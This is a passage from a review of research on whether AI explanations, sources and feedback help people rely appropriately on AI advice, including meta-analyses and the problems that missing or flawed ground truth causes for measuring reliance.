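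Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI based on the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct labelled each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. It was right on half the claims. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page, then had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.

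| | Used the AI's prediction when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be chance. Reasons for the verdict raised both columns by 3 or 4 points, and reasons for the uncertainty lowered both by 1 to 3. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause over-reliance when people have the evidence in front of them. They may be right, but each group made only about 280 decisions about wrong predictions, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is at least 8 points either way. Reasons for the verdict could have increased over-reliance by as much as 12 points without the experiment detecting it.

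Almost two-thirds of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants said the evidence had informed 68% of their decisions and the explanation 52%. Among those given no explanation, 83% opened both documents every time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading.

The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because all three groups had them. A fourth group without them would have made that comparison possible. The difference of 37 to 39 points is much larger than the 10 points for ordinary responses to the LSAT questions, but the tasks and participants were different, and choosing "do more research" is easier than defending one's own answer.

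The third group comes closest to a test of whether faithful explanations lead to better decisions. The researchers generated the reasons for uncertainty by identifying the passages that had most influenced the model's certainty, then telling the model to explain how those passages agreed or conflicted. The reasons for the verdict, by contrast, only had to justify it. Explanations that were closer to the model's workings did not detectably improve reliance, and some participants found them contradictory and confusing. The certainty score did not help either. Participants used 63% of predictions with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had made the AI equally accurate at both levels.

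*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the paper word for word, so the correlation between ratings and behaviour given at the start comes from this same experiment.

The evidence from the quiz tournaments is weaker, but it comes from people who knew their subject and wanted to win. Teams were right 42.8% of the time on their own and 81.7% after seeing the agents' answers. Picking one of the two agents at random would have scored 59.4%. Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, where appropriate switching means changing a wrong answer to a right one.

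The 12% could be a relative increase or a rise of 12 percentage points. The paper gives the figure three times but never gives the rates it compares, and it reports no statistical test for it. If teams switched appropriately half the time without such explanations, a relative increase of 12% would bring them to 56%, and a rise of 12 points would bring them to 62%. The introduction's wording, "12% more often", suggests a relative increase but isn't conclusive.

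No one assigned the explanations at random, either. The agents' builders designed them differently, and agents that cited clues may have been better at answering questions. The paper's analysis supports this possibility, because explanations grounded in the question's clues were more likely to accompany right answers. Teams could therefore have switched for some other good reason.

The same analysis suggests that citations may not solve the problem, since a model can put quotation marks around anything. The presence of quotation marks predicted which of two explanations a team would choose 70% of the time, but it was only a weak sign that the answer was right. Agreement from one AI agent could also mislead teams. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams stayed wrong in 20 of 31 cases.

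### Whether evidence does better than fluent reasons

Checkable evidence probably does better than explanations. In the only randomised comparison, the one with Theta, sources improved discrimination, while explanations only increased agreement. The think-aloud study and the quiz tournaments support this, as does the theory, because a source that contradicts the answer gives the user a reason to doubt it, which a fluent argument from the same model does not. The advantage depends on people opening the source, which they did far more often when it was on the same page than when it was behind a link. It also depends on the quality of the source. Kim and colleagues had vetted theirs, but they cite earlier work which found that search tools built on language models often give inaccurate sources. If a model supports a wrong answer with a wrong source, checking the source will make the user more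 confident in the mistake.

Self-contradiction is the other cue that seems to have helped, but it may become less common. These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek V3, Command-R and Qwen2.5-14B. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, and they are less likely to claim that Paris has hosted more Olympics than Tokyo while also saying that each city has hosted two. The remaining mistakes may be ones that only a specialist or an outside source could expose.

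People may check an AI's answers less when its mistakes are rare. The AI was wrong half the time in the experiments with Theta, the LSAT questions and the fact-checking claims, so participants had many chances to notice errors. Someone whose assistant is wrong once in fifty answers would have to open dozens of sources to catch one error, and might reasonably stop checking. Over-reliance on each wrong answer could then be higher than in any of these experiments, even though the user would end up with fewer wrong answers overall.

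## Reviews and meta-analyses of the effect of transparency

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones, so it can detect effects too small for a single experiment to show. It can also measure how much the results differ and test whether they vary with features of the studies, such as the kind of explanation.

Meta-analyses have pooled the effects of transparency on people's trust in the AI and on the accuracy of their decisions. For appropriate reliance, there are only reviews that sort and count findings. An average effect on trust or accuracy doesn't show whether people relied on the AI more appropriately. In the worked example at the start, explanations raised the number of right answers without improving discrimination between correct and incorrect AI advice, so they would have counted as a success in a meta-analysis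 of accuracy.

### The level of trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The narrow interval is for the average correlation, and the results of individual studies varied much more. About 78% of that variation was not due to chance. Given that much variation, the true correlation could be barely above zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others.

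A pooled correlation between transparency and trust doesn't show whether the trust was appropriate. Suppose two hospitals add explanations to their mammogram programs, and radiologists' trust rises by the same amount in both. The first program is right 95% of the time and the second 60%. Both hospitals would raise the pooled correlation equally, although the explanations at the second have probably made radiologists' trust less appropriate. If they had instead exposed the program's mistakes and lowered trust in it, the result would have been better for patients but would have reduced the correlation.

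Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which means showing people selected information to make them trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which means giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide. But their definition of trust includes both, so the pooled figure mixes persuasion with disclosure.

The sample also has problems. The paper says that qualitative and mixed studies were excluded if they reported no statistics, yet it describes 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those 30 may have reported statistics as well, but the paper doesn't explain how they produced a correlation. It also doesn't separate experiments that assigned explanations at random from surveys in which people rated both a system's explainability and their trust in it. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on everything,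 which would create a correlation even if the explanations had no effect on trust.

The paper also reports its main result a second time as 0.194, with a slightly different interval. It calls the relationship "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another, though the result is weak by the paper's own scale.

### Decision accuracy

Meta-analyses of performance express differences in standard deviations so that they can combine results from different tasks. The standard deviation is roughly how far people's scores typically lie from the average. If the standard deviation in an experiment is 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.5 means 5 percentage points.

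*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of decisions with a right and a wrong answer. People who saw an AI's advice with explanations did better than unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants), but better than people who saw the advice without explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, those gains would be about 5 points and 1 point, so most of the benefit came from the advice rather than the explanations.

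Even the small gain from explanations is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which depends on things like how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which could be due to chance.

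Even the low-risk group's results may be slightly too favourable. Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of an analysis plan published in advance, because such plans are uncommon in this field. This is reasonable, but researchers without a published plan can more easily choose which results to report.

Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on circumstances, but the data support this less clearly than one might expect. Chance could not explain about half of the variation in the gain from explanations. That share fell to 15% after Haag removed five unusual estimates out of 68, while the average hardly changed. Most experiments are therefore consistent with roughly the same very small gain in accuracy, and a few found something different. Those few could still be the most interesting if they are cases like the Siemens factory.

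The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to the average gain, which was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered, 0.07 for those that showed similar examples and −0.02 for those that showed what would have changed the AI's answer. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation suits the task. This is plausible and close to Fok and Weld's argument about verification, but the meta-analysis could not test it because it had no measure of suitability.

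The meta-analysis also couldn't test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, because most of the studies didn't report the relevant measures or varied too little. Explanations may have helped people spot mistakes, or they may just have persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were. Some people in the comparison groups saw a confidence score and others saw only an answer, so the average may understate what explanations add to an answer alone.

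Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made a more demanding comparison, between people working with an AI and whichever of the two did better alone. They gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 effect sizes, each the standardised difference for one experimental condition or measure. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so they didn't achieve human–AI synergy, which means doing better than both.

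The first of those figures is probably somewhat too high. An earlier version, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), reports signs that studies were more likely to be published if people did better with the AI than alone, but no such signs for synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues then tested whether synergy varied with features of the experiments, including whether people saw explanations or the AI's confidence. Neither made a significant difference, and they suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on both.

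That advice goes further than the test can support. The test compares conditions with explanations to conditions without them, and these often came from different experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems. Of the variation in synergy, 97.7% was beyond what chance would produce, so a modest effect of explanations could easily be hidden by the other differences. Haag's comparison is better suited to the question because it compares people with and without explanations in the same experiment. These meta-analyses have no comparable pooled estimate for confidence scores, so the evidence on those is even more limited.

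The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the AI's 73%.

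They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The gains are better evidence for this than the losses. People who already outperform the AI can normally improve by taking its advice only if they take it mostly where it is right and they are wrong. The losses don't require this explanation, since anyone who overrules a better AI more or less at random will lower the score.

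The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a given system, because it depends on how often researchers chose an AI that was better than their participants. AI systems have improved greatly since these experiments, so adding a person probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks.

### Learning from the right answers

In most of these experiments, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined the same 370 effect sizes and found that participants in the typical study made 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and were not told which ones they had got right. Only 98 effect sizes came from conditions with feedback, which participants nearly always received after every decision.

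The table shows the average synergy with and without feedback. The last row comes from the supplement to an earlier version, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026). A negative number means people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
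| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

When people saw an AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the human and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people also got feedback, the estimated synergy was positive, but its interval includes zero. Among people who saw explanations, feedback was associated with higher synergy (a difference of 0.60, interval 0 to 0.94). The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence that explanations and feedback together produce any synergy. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

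This pattern is plausible because people may need to see some of the AI's mistakes to learn what its explanations look like when it is wrong.

But the reanalysis doesn't establish that feedback makes explanations useful, because none of the experiments varied the feedback. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes from five publications, according to the list in the earlier version. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as the participants. A person and an AI together can most easily outperform either alone when the two are about equally good. Studies with feedback might therefore show more synergy for reasons unrelated to feedback.

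Their results on beer reviews also show that positive synergy can occur without a benefit from explanations. People who saw explanations did better than either people working alone or the AI alone, which counts as synergy with explanations and feedback, but they did no better than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

Berger and colleagues tried to rule out other causes by adding each of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered to the analysis alongside feedback. The direction of the effect stayed the same every time. This is somewhat reassuring, but it gives little information about the size of the effect, and several differences between the studies could still combine to produce it. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational. In the earlier version of their article, they concluded that explanations increase synergy "only" when people get feedback,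 but they softened this to "mainly" in the published version.

They also looked at three studies with data on every decision. Participants gradually learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Participants may only have learned how accurate the AI was overall, which they could have been told at the start. Learning to recognise its individual mistakes would be more valuable, but is harder to show.

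An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. Everyone would then make a final set of decisions without feedback, and the researchers would compare the groups' discrimination on these decisions. If explanations improved discrimination only in people who had received feedback, the pessimistic averages would be due in good part to how researchers run their experiments. The averages would still be realistic for users who never learn whether the AI was right.

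### Appropriate reliance

The review of appropriate trust by Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues covers 65 papers published up to June 2022. About 52% of them used transparency to try to make trust appropriate, but only about 37% reported its effect. Some studies found that transparency helped, and others found that it didn't.

Raees and Papangelis sort the common interventions in their 22 studies by whether they improved appropriate reliance:

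| Positive | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Making people think before they accept advice | Explanations by example | Difficult tasks |
| Deductive explanations, which reason from a rule to the answer | Explanations by feature | A poor first impression of the AI |
| A second opinion | Showing the AI's uncertainty | Self-assessment |
| Cognitive effort | | Domain knowledge |

Most of the entries in the first column make people think harder or give them another view. The usual forms of transparency are nearly all in the second. (Several entries in the third, such as difficult tasks, are circumstances and not something a designer would add to help users.)

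The table makes explanations look less useful than the underlying studies do. It lists the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped, under cognitive effort instead of explanations. Its entry for showing the AI's uncertainty rests on a single study, which was mainly about people's confidence in themselves.

A tally like this also can't distinguish an intervention that does nothing from one whose effect is too small for the studies to detect. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain in accuracy as small as Haag's 0.09. The studies in the review averaged about 309 participants. A study of that size, split into two groups, would detect such a gain about one time in eight, so a review that counted results would usually list a real but small benefit under "no effect". Effects on reliance may be larger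 than effects on accuracy, and so easier to detect, but the review doesn't estimate their size.

The positive results call for caution for a different reason. Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance. According to the review's coding, the maze experiments and Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. Over-reliance could fall simply because people become warier of all advice, so these results don't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

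Twenty of the 22 studies also tested novices, people with no particular knowledge of the task, and seven used a simulated AI. The Siemens workers, who had the clearest gain from explanations, were not novices.

Neither review averages discrimination across studies, although that average would best answer the question. One obstacle is that researchers use many different measures, but this is becoming less of a problem. Ten of the 22 studies report RAIR and nine report RSR. For tasks with two possible answers, researchers could use these measures to calculate discrimination with and without explanations in each study that has both groups, then average the differences. Such an analysis would include few studies at first, and only tasks with established right answers.

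## Why ground truth is often missing, and what that does to the measures

In a summary table in their review of appropriate trust, Mehrotra and colleagues list the need for ground truth as a drawback of concentrating on transparency. Ground truth is often unavailable, they write, and sometimes there is "really no 'ground' at all". They recommend adding surveys or interviews after the experiment, but the table doesn't explain why transparency should need ground truth.

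Only some forms of transparency, such as calibrated confidence scores and stated error rates, require verified answers. A hospital can show a radiologist the red patch an AI marked on a scan without knowing whether the patient has cancer, and a chatbot can link to its sources even if nobody has checked its answer.

The claim that transparency made trust more appropriate always needs ground truth. To check whether a radiologist's general trust in a program fits its overall accuracy, a researcher needs verified answers for a representative sample of scans. Checking whether the radiologist follows the program on the right scans requires verified answers for the scans she read. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis excluded from their review any study that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy.

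### Answers that come late or only for some decisions

Sometimes the right answer doesn't exist yet. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines the gap between what decision-makers care about and what datasets record. One of its examples is whether a defendant commits another crime within two years. A researcher who tested a new system on this week's defendants would have to wait two years to score the experiment, and by then the court might have replaced the system. Researchers usually use old cases with known outcomes instead, which works as long as defendants, courts and policing haven't changed much.

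Waiting for the outcome doesn't help if the decision prevents anyone from observing it. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them.

Suppose a judge is inclined to release 20 defendants, but an AI advises detaining all of them. The judge follows the AI in 12 cases and releases the other eight defendants, two of whom fail to return to court. If advice to detain counts as right when the defendant would have failed to return, the AI was right about two of the eight and wrong about six. Nobody can know what the 12 detained defendants would have done.

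- If all 12 would have fled, the judge followed the AI in 12 of the 14 cases where it was right and none of the six where it was wrong. Discrimination is 0.86.
- If all 12 would have returned, the judge followed it in neither of the two cases where it was right and in 12 of the 18 where it was wrong. Discrimination is −0.67.

A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, because each new detention adds another unknown. When the AI advises release and the judge was inclined to detain, we see the outcome only if the judge follows the advice. Similarly, the radiologist's patients usually have a biopsy only if she calls them back.

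Researchers can use assumptions to make up for missing ground truth. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the method Lakkaraju's team proposed relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others, so that researchers can use a lenient judge's cases to infer what might have happened in a strict judge's. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods for the same problem by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated them in a criminal justice setting. D'Amour says the core difficulty is that researchers must evaluate a new system with data from the decision process it is meant to improve.

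Decisions can also change the outcome. If a program predicts that a student will fail, and the student passes after the school provides a tutor, the prediction may still have been right about what would have happened without the tutor. A teacher who followed the program's advice could appear to have relied on a wrong prediction when she had in fact prevented the failure.

### Labels that differ from the truth

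Other datasets have an answer for every case, but to a slightly different question. Hospitals want to know which patients need the most care, but have records of what each patient's care cost. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but have records of who was re-arrested. Employers want to know how well someone will do a job, but have the supervisor's reviews. Guerdan and colleagues call the recorded outcome a proxy label.

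Two equally ill patients can have very different healthcare costs if one struggles to get an appointment. An AI trained to predict cost will then underestimate that patient's need. A nurse who notices this and overrules the AI is right about the patient, but an experiment scored on cost would count her decision as under-reliance. As of 2023, Guerdan and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tried to separate this kind of justified scepticism from a dislike of algorithms.

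They also examined 72 experiments on how people make decisions with predictive AI. In 66 of them (about 92%), the design assumed that the label was the same as the outcome people cared about, that the person and the AI had the same information about each case, and that the decision didn't affect the outcome. The other six included complications such as information that only the person had. None of the 72 varied how much a decision changed the outcome.

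Chouldechova and colleagues, whom Guerdan's team cite, suggest spotting proxies by imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and asking what would still be worrying about using it. A model that perfectly predicted re-arrest would still miss every crime the police never solved and would include people arrested for things they didn't do. There would be nothing to worry about if a model perfectly predicted the number of jellybeans in a jar, which is one reason researchers like to use that task.

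Experts often supply the label when nothing else can. The 2024 recommendations *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* give the reading of medical images as an example of a label that rests on subjective assessment. If experts disagree, the label depends on who gives it. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a scan suspicious and 40% would call it normal. A majority vote of three randomly chosen radiologists would label it normal about 35% of the time. A user who made the same decision about the same advice could therefore count as over-relying or as relying appropriately, depending on which three radiologists were chosen.

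A biopsy could in principle settle that disagreement, but no equivalent test exists for judgments such as whether an online comment is "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that such labels vary considerably with who the raters are, what instructions they receive and the context.

### Answer keys that are wrong

Choosing a technical task with an automatic test doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, mostly used to compare AI models. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, then writes a fix. The fix counts as right only if it passes every test in a set hidden from the model.

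People had already checked this answer key with unusual care. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the unfair ones. About a year and a half later, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in the final set, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%).

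In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed. In another 18.8%, the tests also covered things the description didn't mention. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered two other faults. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

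The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, and flawed problems are more common among those. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the set would still be flawed. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and has since audited it in a similar way.

SWE-bench Verified measures models, and the audit didn't involve users. But if an experimenter asked programmers to accept or reject a model's fixes and used these tests to score their decisions, a programmer who correctly accepted a working fix could be marked as over-relying. The benchmark could also mislead users through the accuracy figures that developers publish, because faulty tests lower a model's score and exposure to the solutions during training raises it. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions.

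### Answers that nobody has checked

Ground truth can also be missing because no one has done the work of checking. Suppose a language model writes hundreds of mathematical proofs. Some are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, but the rest are in ordinary prose. Each prose proof is either valid or not, but until someone works through it, a researcher can't tell whether a mathematician who accepts it is relying on the model appropriately.

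Ordinary chatbot answers are easier to check individually, but there are far too many to check them all. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) addresses this by using up to 15 indicators to try to predict whether an output is trustworthy. It evaluates those predictions using balanced accuracy, which requires outputs that already have labels, so testing this substitute for ground truth still takes some ground truth.

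### Questions with no single right answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that over-reliance is harder to detect when people ask language models about life choices, creative work or ethics. A single reply can also mix different kinds of claim. If someone asks whether to leave nursing for software, the reply may state the average salary, predict that demand will grow and conclude that the person would be happier. Anyone can look up the salary and check the prediction later. Whether the person would be happier depends partly on what they come to value, and there may be no fact about it yet.

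Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply the idea of calibrated trust to problems it doesn't fit. They borrow decision theory's distinction between "small-world" problems, where people can list all the options and everything that might happen, and "large-world" problems, where people can't do this and may not even be sure what they want.

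Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. A standard experiment would score this as appropriate reliance, since the AI was right and the hiker followed it. But path length was probably the wrong thing to ask about. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, and the score doesn't cover those options.

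The question the AI answered in this story had a ground truth, but there was no right answer to the question of what the hiker should have been deciding. Benk and Sokol think that most of the difficulty in real decisions lies in that second question. They concede that judging decisions by how people made them is hard, because most people would balk at calling the hike a success, however sensibly she had reasoned.

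They also argue that the decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues can't handle such cases, because it assumes the payoffs are known. This seems too pessimistic for the hiker, who could at least say roughly how much an hour's delay matters to her compared with a head injury. The objection is stronger when the advice changes what the person wants. Suppose an AI persuades the nurse that money matters more than she thought, and she moves to software and is pleased with the result. She may have over-relied on the AI by the values she held before the conversation, but not by those she holds now. A researcher would have to choose which values to judge her by, and couldn't settle that choice with data.

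### What random label errors do

Labels that are wrong at random make people look worse at judging advice than they are. Take the hypothetical experiment from the start, with yes-or-no answers and 60 disagreements. The AI is right in 40 of them, and without explanations users follow it in 24 of those 40 and in 8 of the other 20. Now suppose that 20% of the labels are flipped at random. The 60 disagreements stay the same, because they depend only on what the user and the AI answered, but some of them move to the wrong column. (The numbers are averages over many random flips, so some are fractions.)

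| | AI truly right | User truly right | Total | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "AI right" | 32 | 4 | 36 | 19.2 + 1.6 = 20.8 |
| Labelled "user right" | 8 | 16 | 24 | 4.8 + 6.4 = 11.2 |

The measured RAIR is 20.8/36, or about 0.58 instead of 0.60, and the measured RSR is 12.8/24, or about 0.53 instead of 0.60. Discrimination falls much further, from 0.20 to about 0.11, because each group now contains some cases that belong in the other, which makes users' behaviour in the two groups look more alike.

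If label errors are unrelated to whether the user followed the AI, the measured discrimination is the true one multiplied by a simple factor:

factor = share of "AI right" labels that are correct + share of "user right" labels that are correct − 1

Here that is 32/36 + 16/24 − 1, or about 0.56. Even a perfect user, with a true discrimination of 1, would score only 0.56 against this answer key.

Explanations don't change discrimination in this example, and the faulty labels don't hide that, since measured discrimination is 0.11 with and without explanations. But if explanations did improve discrimination, the faulty labels would shrink the measured improvement by nearly half, and a researcher would need about three times as many participants to detect it. This could explain some of the null results in the literature, although nobody knows how many because few studies report how often their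 labels are wrong.

A researcher who knows that 20% of labels are flipped at random can correct for the errors. To recover the true number of disagreements in which the AI was right, they subtract 20% of all 60 disagreements from the 36 labelled that way and divide the result by 0.6, which gives 40. The same calculation for the cases in which users followed the AI corrects the 20.8 to 24. But someone has to verify a sample of the answers to establish both that the error rate is 20% and that the errors are random.

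### Labels that share the AI's errors

Errors in the labels often aren't random. Cost records are an inaccurate measure of patients' need for care, and an AI trained on them to predict cost will learn the same inaccuracies. The recommendations on health datasets mention labels produced by another algorithm, which may fail on the same cases as the AI under test. Human labellers can also share the AI's errors if they saw its answer first, or if a harmless shadow on a scan looks like a tumour to both them and the AI.

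When the label and the AI are wrong in the same way, the AI counts as correct. A user who follows the AI's wrong advice then counts as having relied on it appropriately, and a user who rejects it counts as having under-relied.

In the next table, 12 of the 60 labels are still wrong, but they fall on different cases. In the third row, all 12 wrong labels agree with wrong AI advice, and users follow that advice as often as they follow the AI's other errors. In the last row, the wrong labels fall on the cases most likely to fool users, so they cover all the wrong advice that users followed. Each cell gives the figure without explanations, then with them.

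| Answer key | Times users appear to follow wrong advice | RSR | Discrimination | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8, 12 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20 | 36, 40 |
| 12 random errors | 11.2, 16 | 0.53, 0.33 | 0.11, 0.11 | 33.6, 36 |
| 12 shared errors, typical cases | 3.2, 4.8 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.15 | 33.6, 42.4 |
| 12 shared errors, cases that fool users | 0, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.85 | 40, 52 |

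In this example, random errors exaggerate over-reliance and understate the gain in right answers, while shared errors do the opposite. With typical cases, the apparent gain from explanations rises from 4 right answers to 8.8.

Explanations actually made users follow wrong advice 12 times instead of 8 and did not improve their discrimination. Yet in the last row, which is the worst case, users seem never to follow wrong advice, and explanations seem to improve their discrimination greatly. Real shared errors probably fall between the last two rows, since an appearance that misleads both the AI and the labellers is likely to mislead users more often than usual.

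Errors like those in SWE-bench Verified, where the answer key marks correct output as wrong, have the opposite effect. If the key wrongly rejected 12 of the AI's 40 right answers, and users followed those 12 as often as the other right answers, then users without explanations would appear to follow wrong advice about 15 times instead of 8.

In every row of the table, users switched to the AI's answer 32 times without explanations and 44 times with them, so the record of their choices can't show which row describes a given experiment. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes a related point about differences between groups of patients, which may come from biased labels or a real difference in health. It calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data" and says that investigating them nearly always requires consulting experts in the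 field.

### Numerical estimates and changing systems

The measures can be undefined even when ground truth is available. About 40% of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed used yes-or-no decisions about whether to follow the AI. They found no paper that explained how to calculate appropriate trust for tasks such as estimating a price, because no clear boundary separates right estimates from wrong ones.

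Suppose an apartment sells for $1,000,000. A user first estimates $880,000, sees an AI's estimate of $1,080,000 and settles halfway between them, on $980,000. The AI was off by 8%, so its estimate counts as right if the researcher accepts errors of up to 10%, and as wrong if the limit is 5%. The choice of limit therefore determines whether the user is counted as moving towards a right answer or a wrong one. Either way, the user's error fell from 12% to 2%, and adopting the AI's estimate would have reduced it only to 8%.

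Another option is to drop the categories and score how close people get to the true price, similar in spirit to valuing decisions by their payoff. This avoids the arbitrary limit, but the average error, like the number of right answers in yes-or-no tasks, can improve just because people rely more on a better AI.

Changes in a system's reliability are a separate problem. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that is reliable in dry weather but less so in rain, and found that only five of the papers they reviewed mentioned the issue. Some changes are harder to notice than rain. A radiologist may not know that the hospital's supplier updated the program overnight, and trust that suited the old version may not suit the new one.

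Measuring the change takes many verified answers. A hospital would need about 1,100 verified scans from before the update and another 1,100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a program's accuracy from 80% to 75%. If biopsies and follow-up scans produce 200 verified answers a month, collecting enough would take more than five months for each version, and the supplier may well release another update in that time.

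### Whether results from known answers carry over

A defender of the standard experiments could reply that none of this matters much, because the person using the AI never knows the right answer when deciding, whether or not the researcher does. The participants who read about Theta's answers saw text and links and had to make up their minds, just as they would at home. If behaviour depends on what people see, then findings from cases where researchers know the right answer should also hold in cases where they don't.

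This is a good argument, and it probably holds for the most common finding in the experiments, that explanations make people accept more of an AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. That effect doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone knows the correct answer. A fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis would presumably persuade medical students whether or not a professor had already settled the case.

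The benefits of transparency are less likely to carry over to tasks without known answers. The heatmaps in the factory and the lines through mazes probably helped because people could easily check them. If a user can easily check an answer, a researcher usually can too. Tasks with known answers are therefore more likely to be ones where explanations let people verify the AI, so experiments that use them may make explanations look more useful than they are on other tasks.

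Users also can't learn from their mistakes if they never find out the right answers. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that feedback makes explanations more useful, but nobody should expect the same benefit in a bail court, where judges never learn what the people they detained would have done if released.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking whether the experiment and the real setting have the same structure. Results from counting jellybeans should carry over best to tasks like judging forest cover from satellite images, where the label is close to the truth and nobody's decision affects the outcome. By this standard, Wang and Yin's results on forests carry over more safely than their results on reoffending, the task where explanations helped more.

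A hospital could test part of the defender's argument. Some of its scans are followed by a biopsy within weeks, while others can be checked only after years of follow-up. Radiologists could read both kinds with the program's help, and researchers could score the second kind once the outcomes were known. If discrimination were about the same for both, that would be some evidence that results from quickly settled cases also hold for slower ones.

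Questions without a right answer can't be tested this way. Benk and Sokol complain that researchers often turn open problems into closed ones to use the usual measures. For example, an experiment that gives people two career options and marks one as correct can measure how readily they take the AI's advice, but not whether they would take it appropriately in their own lives. Discrimination isn't defined there because there is no right or wrong advice to tell apart.

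## Studies that work with partial ground truth

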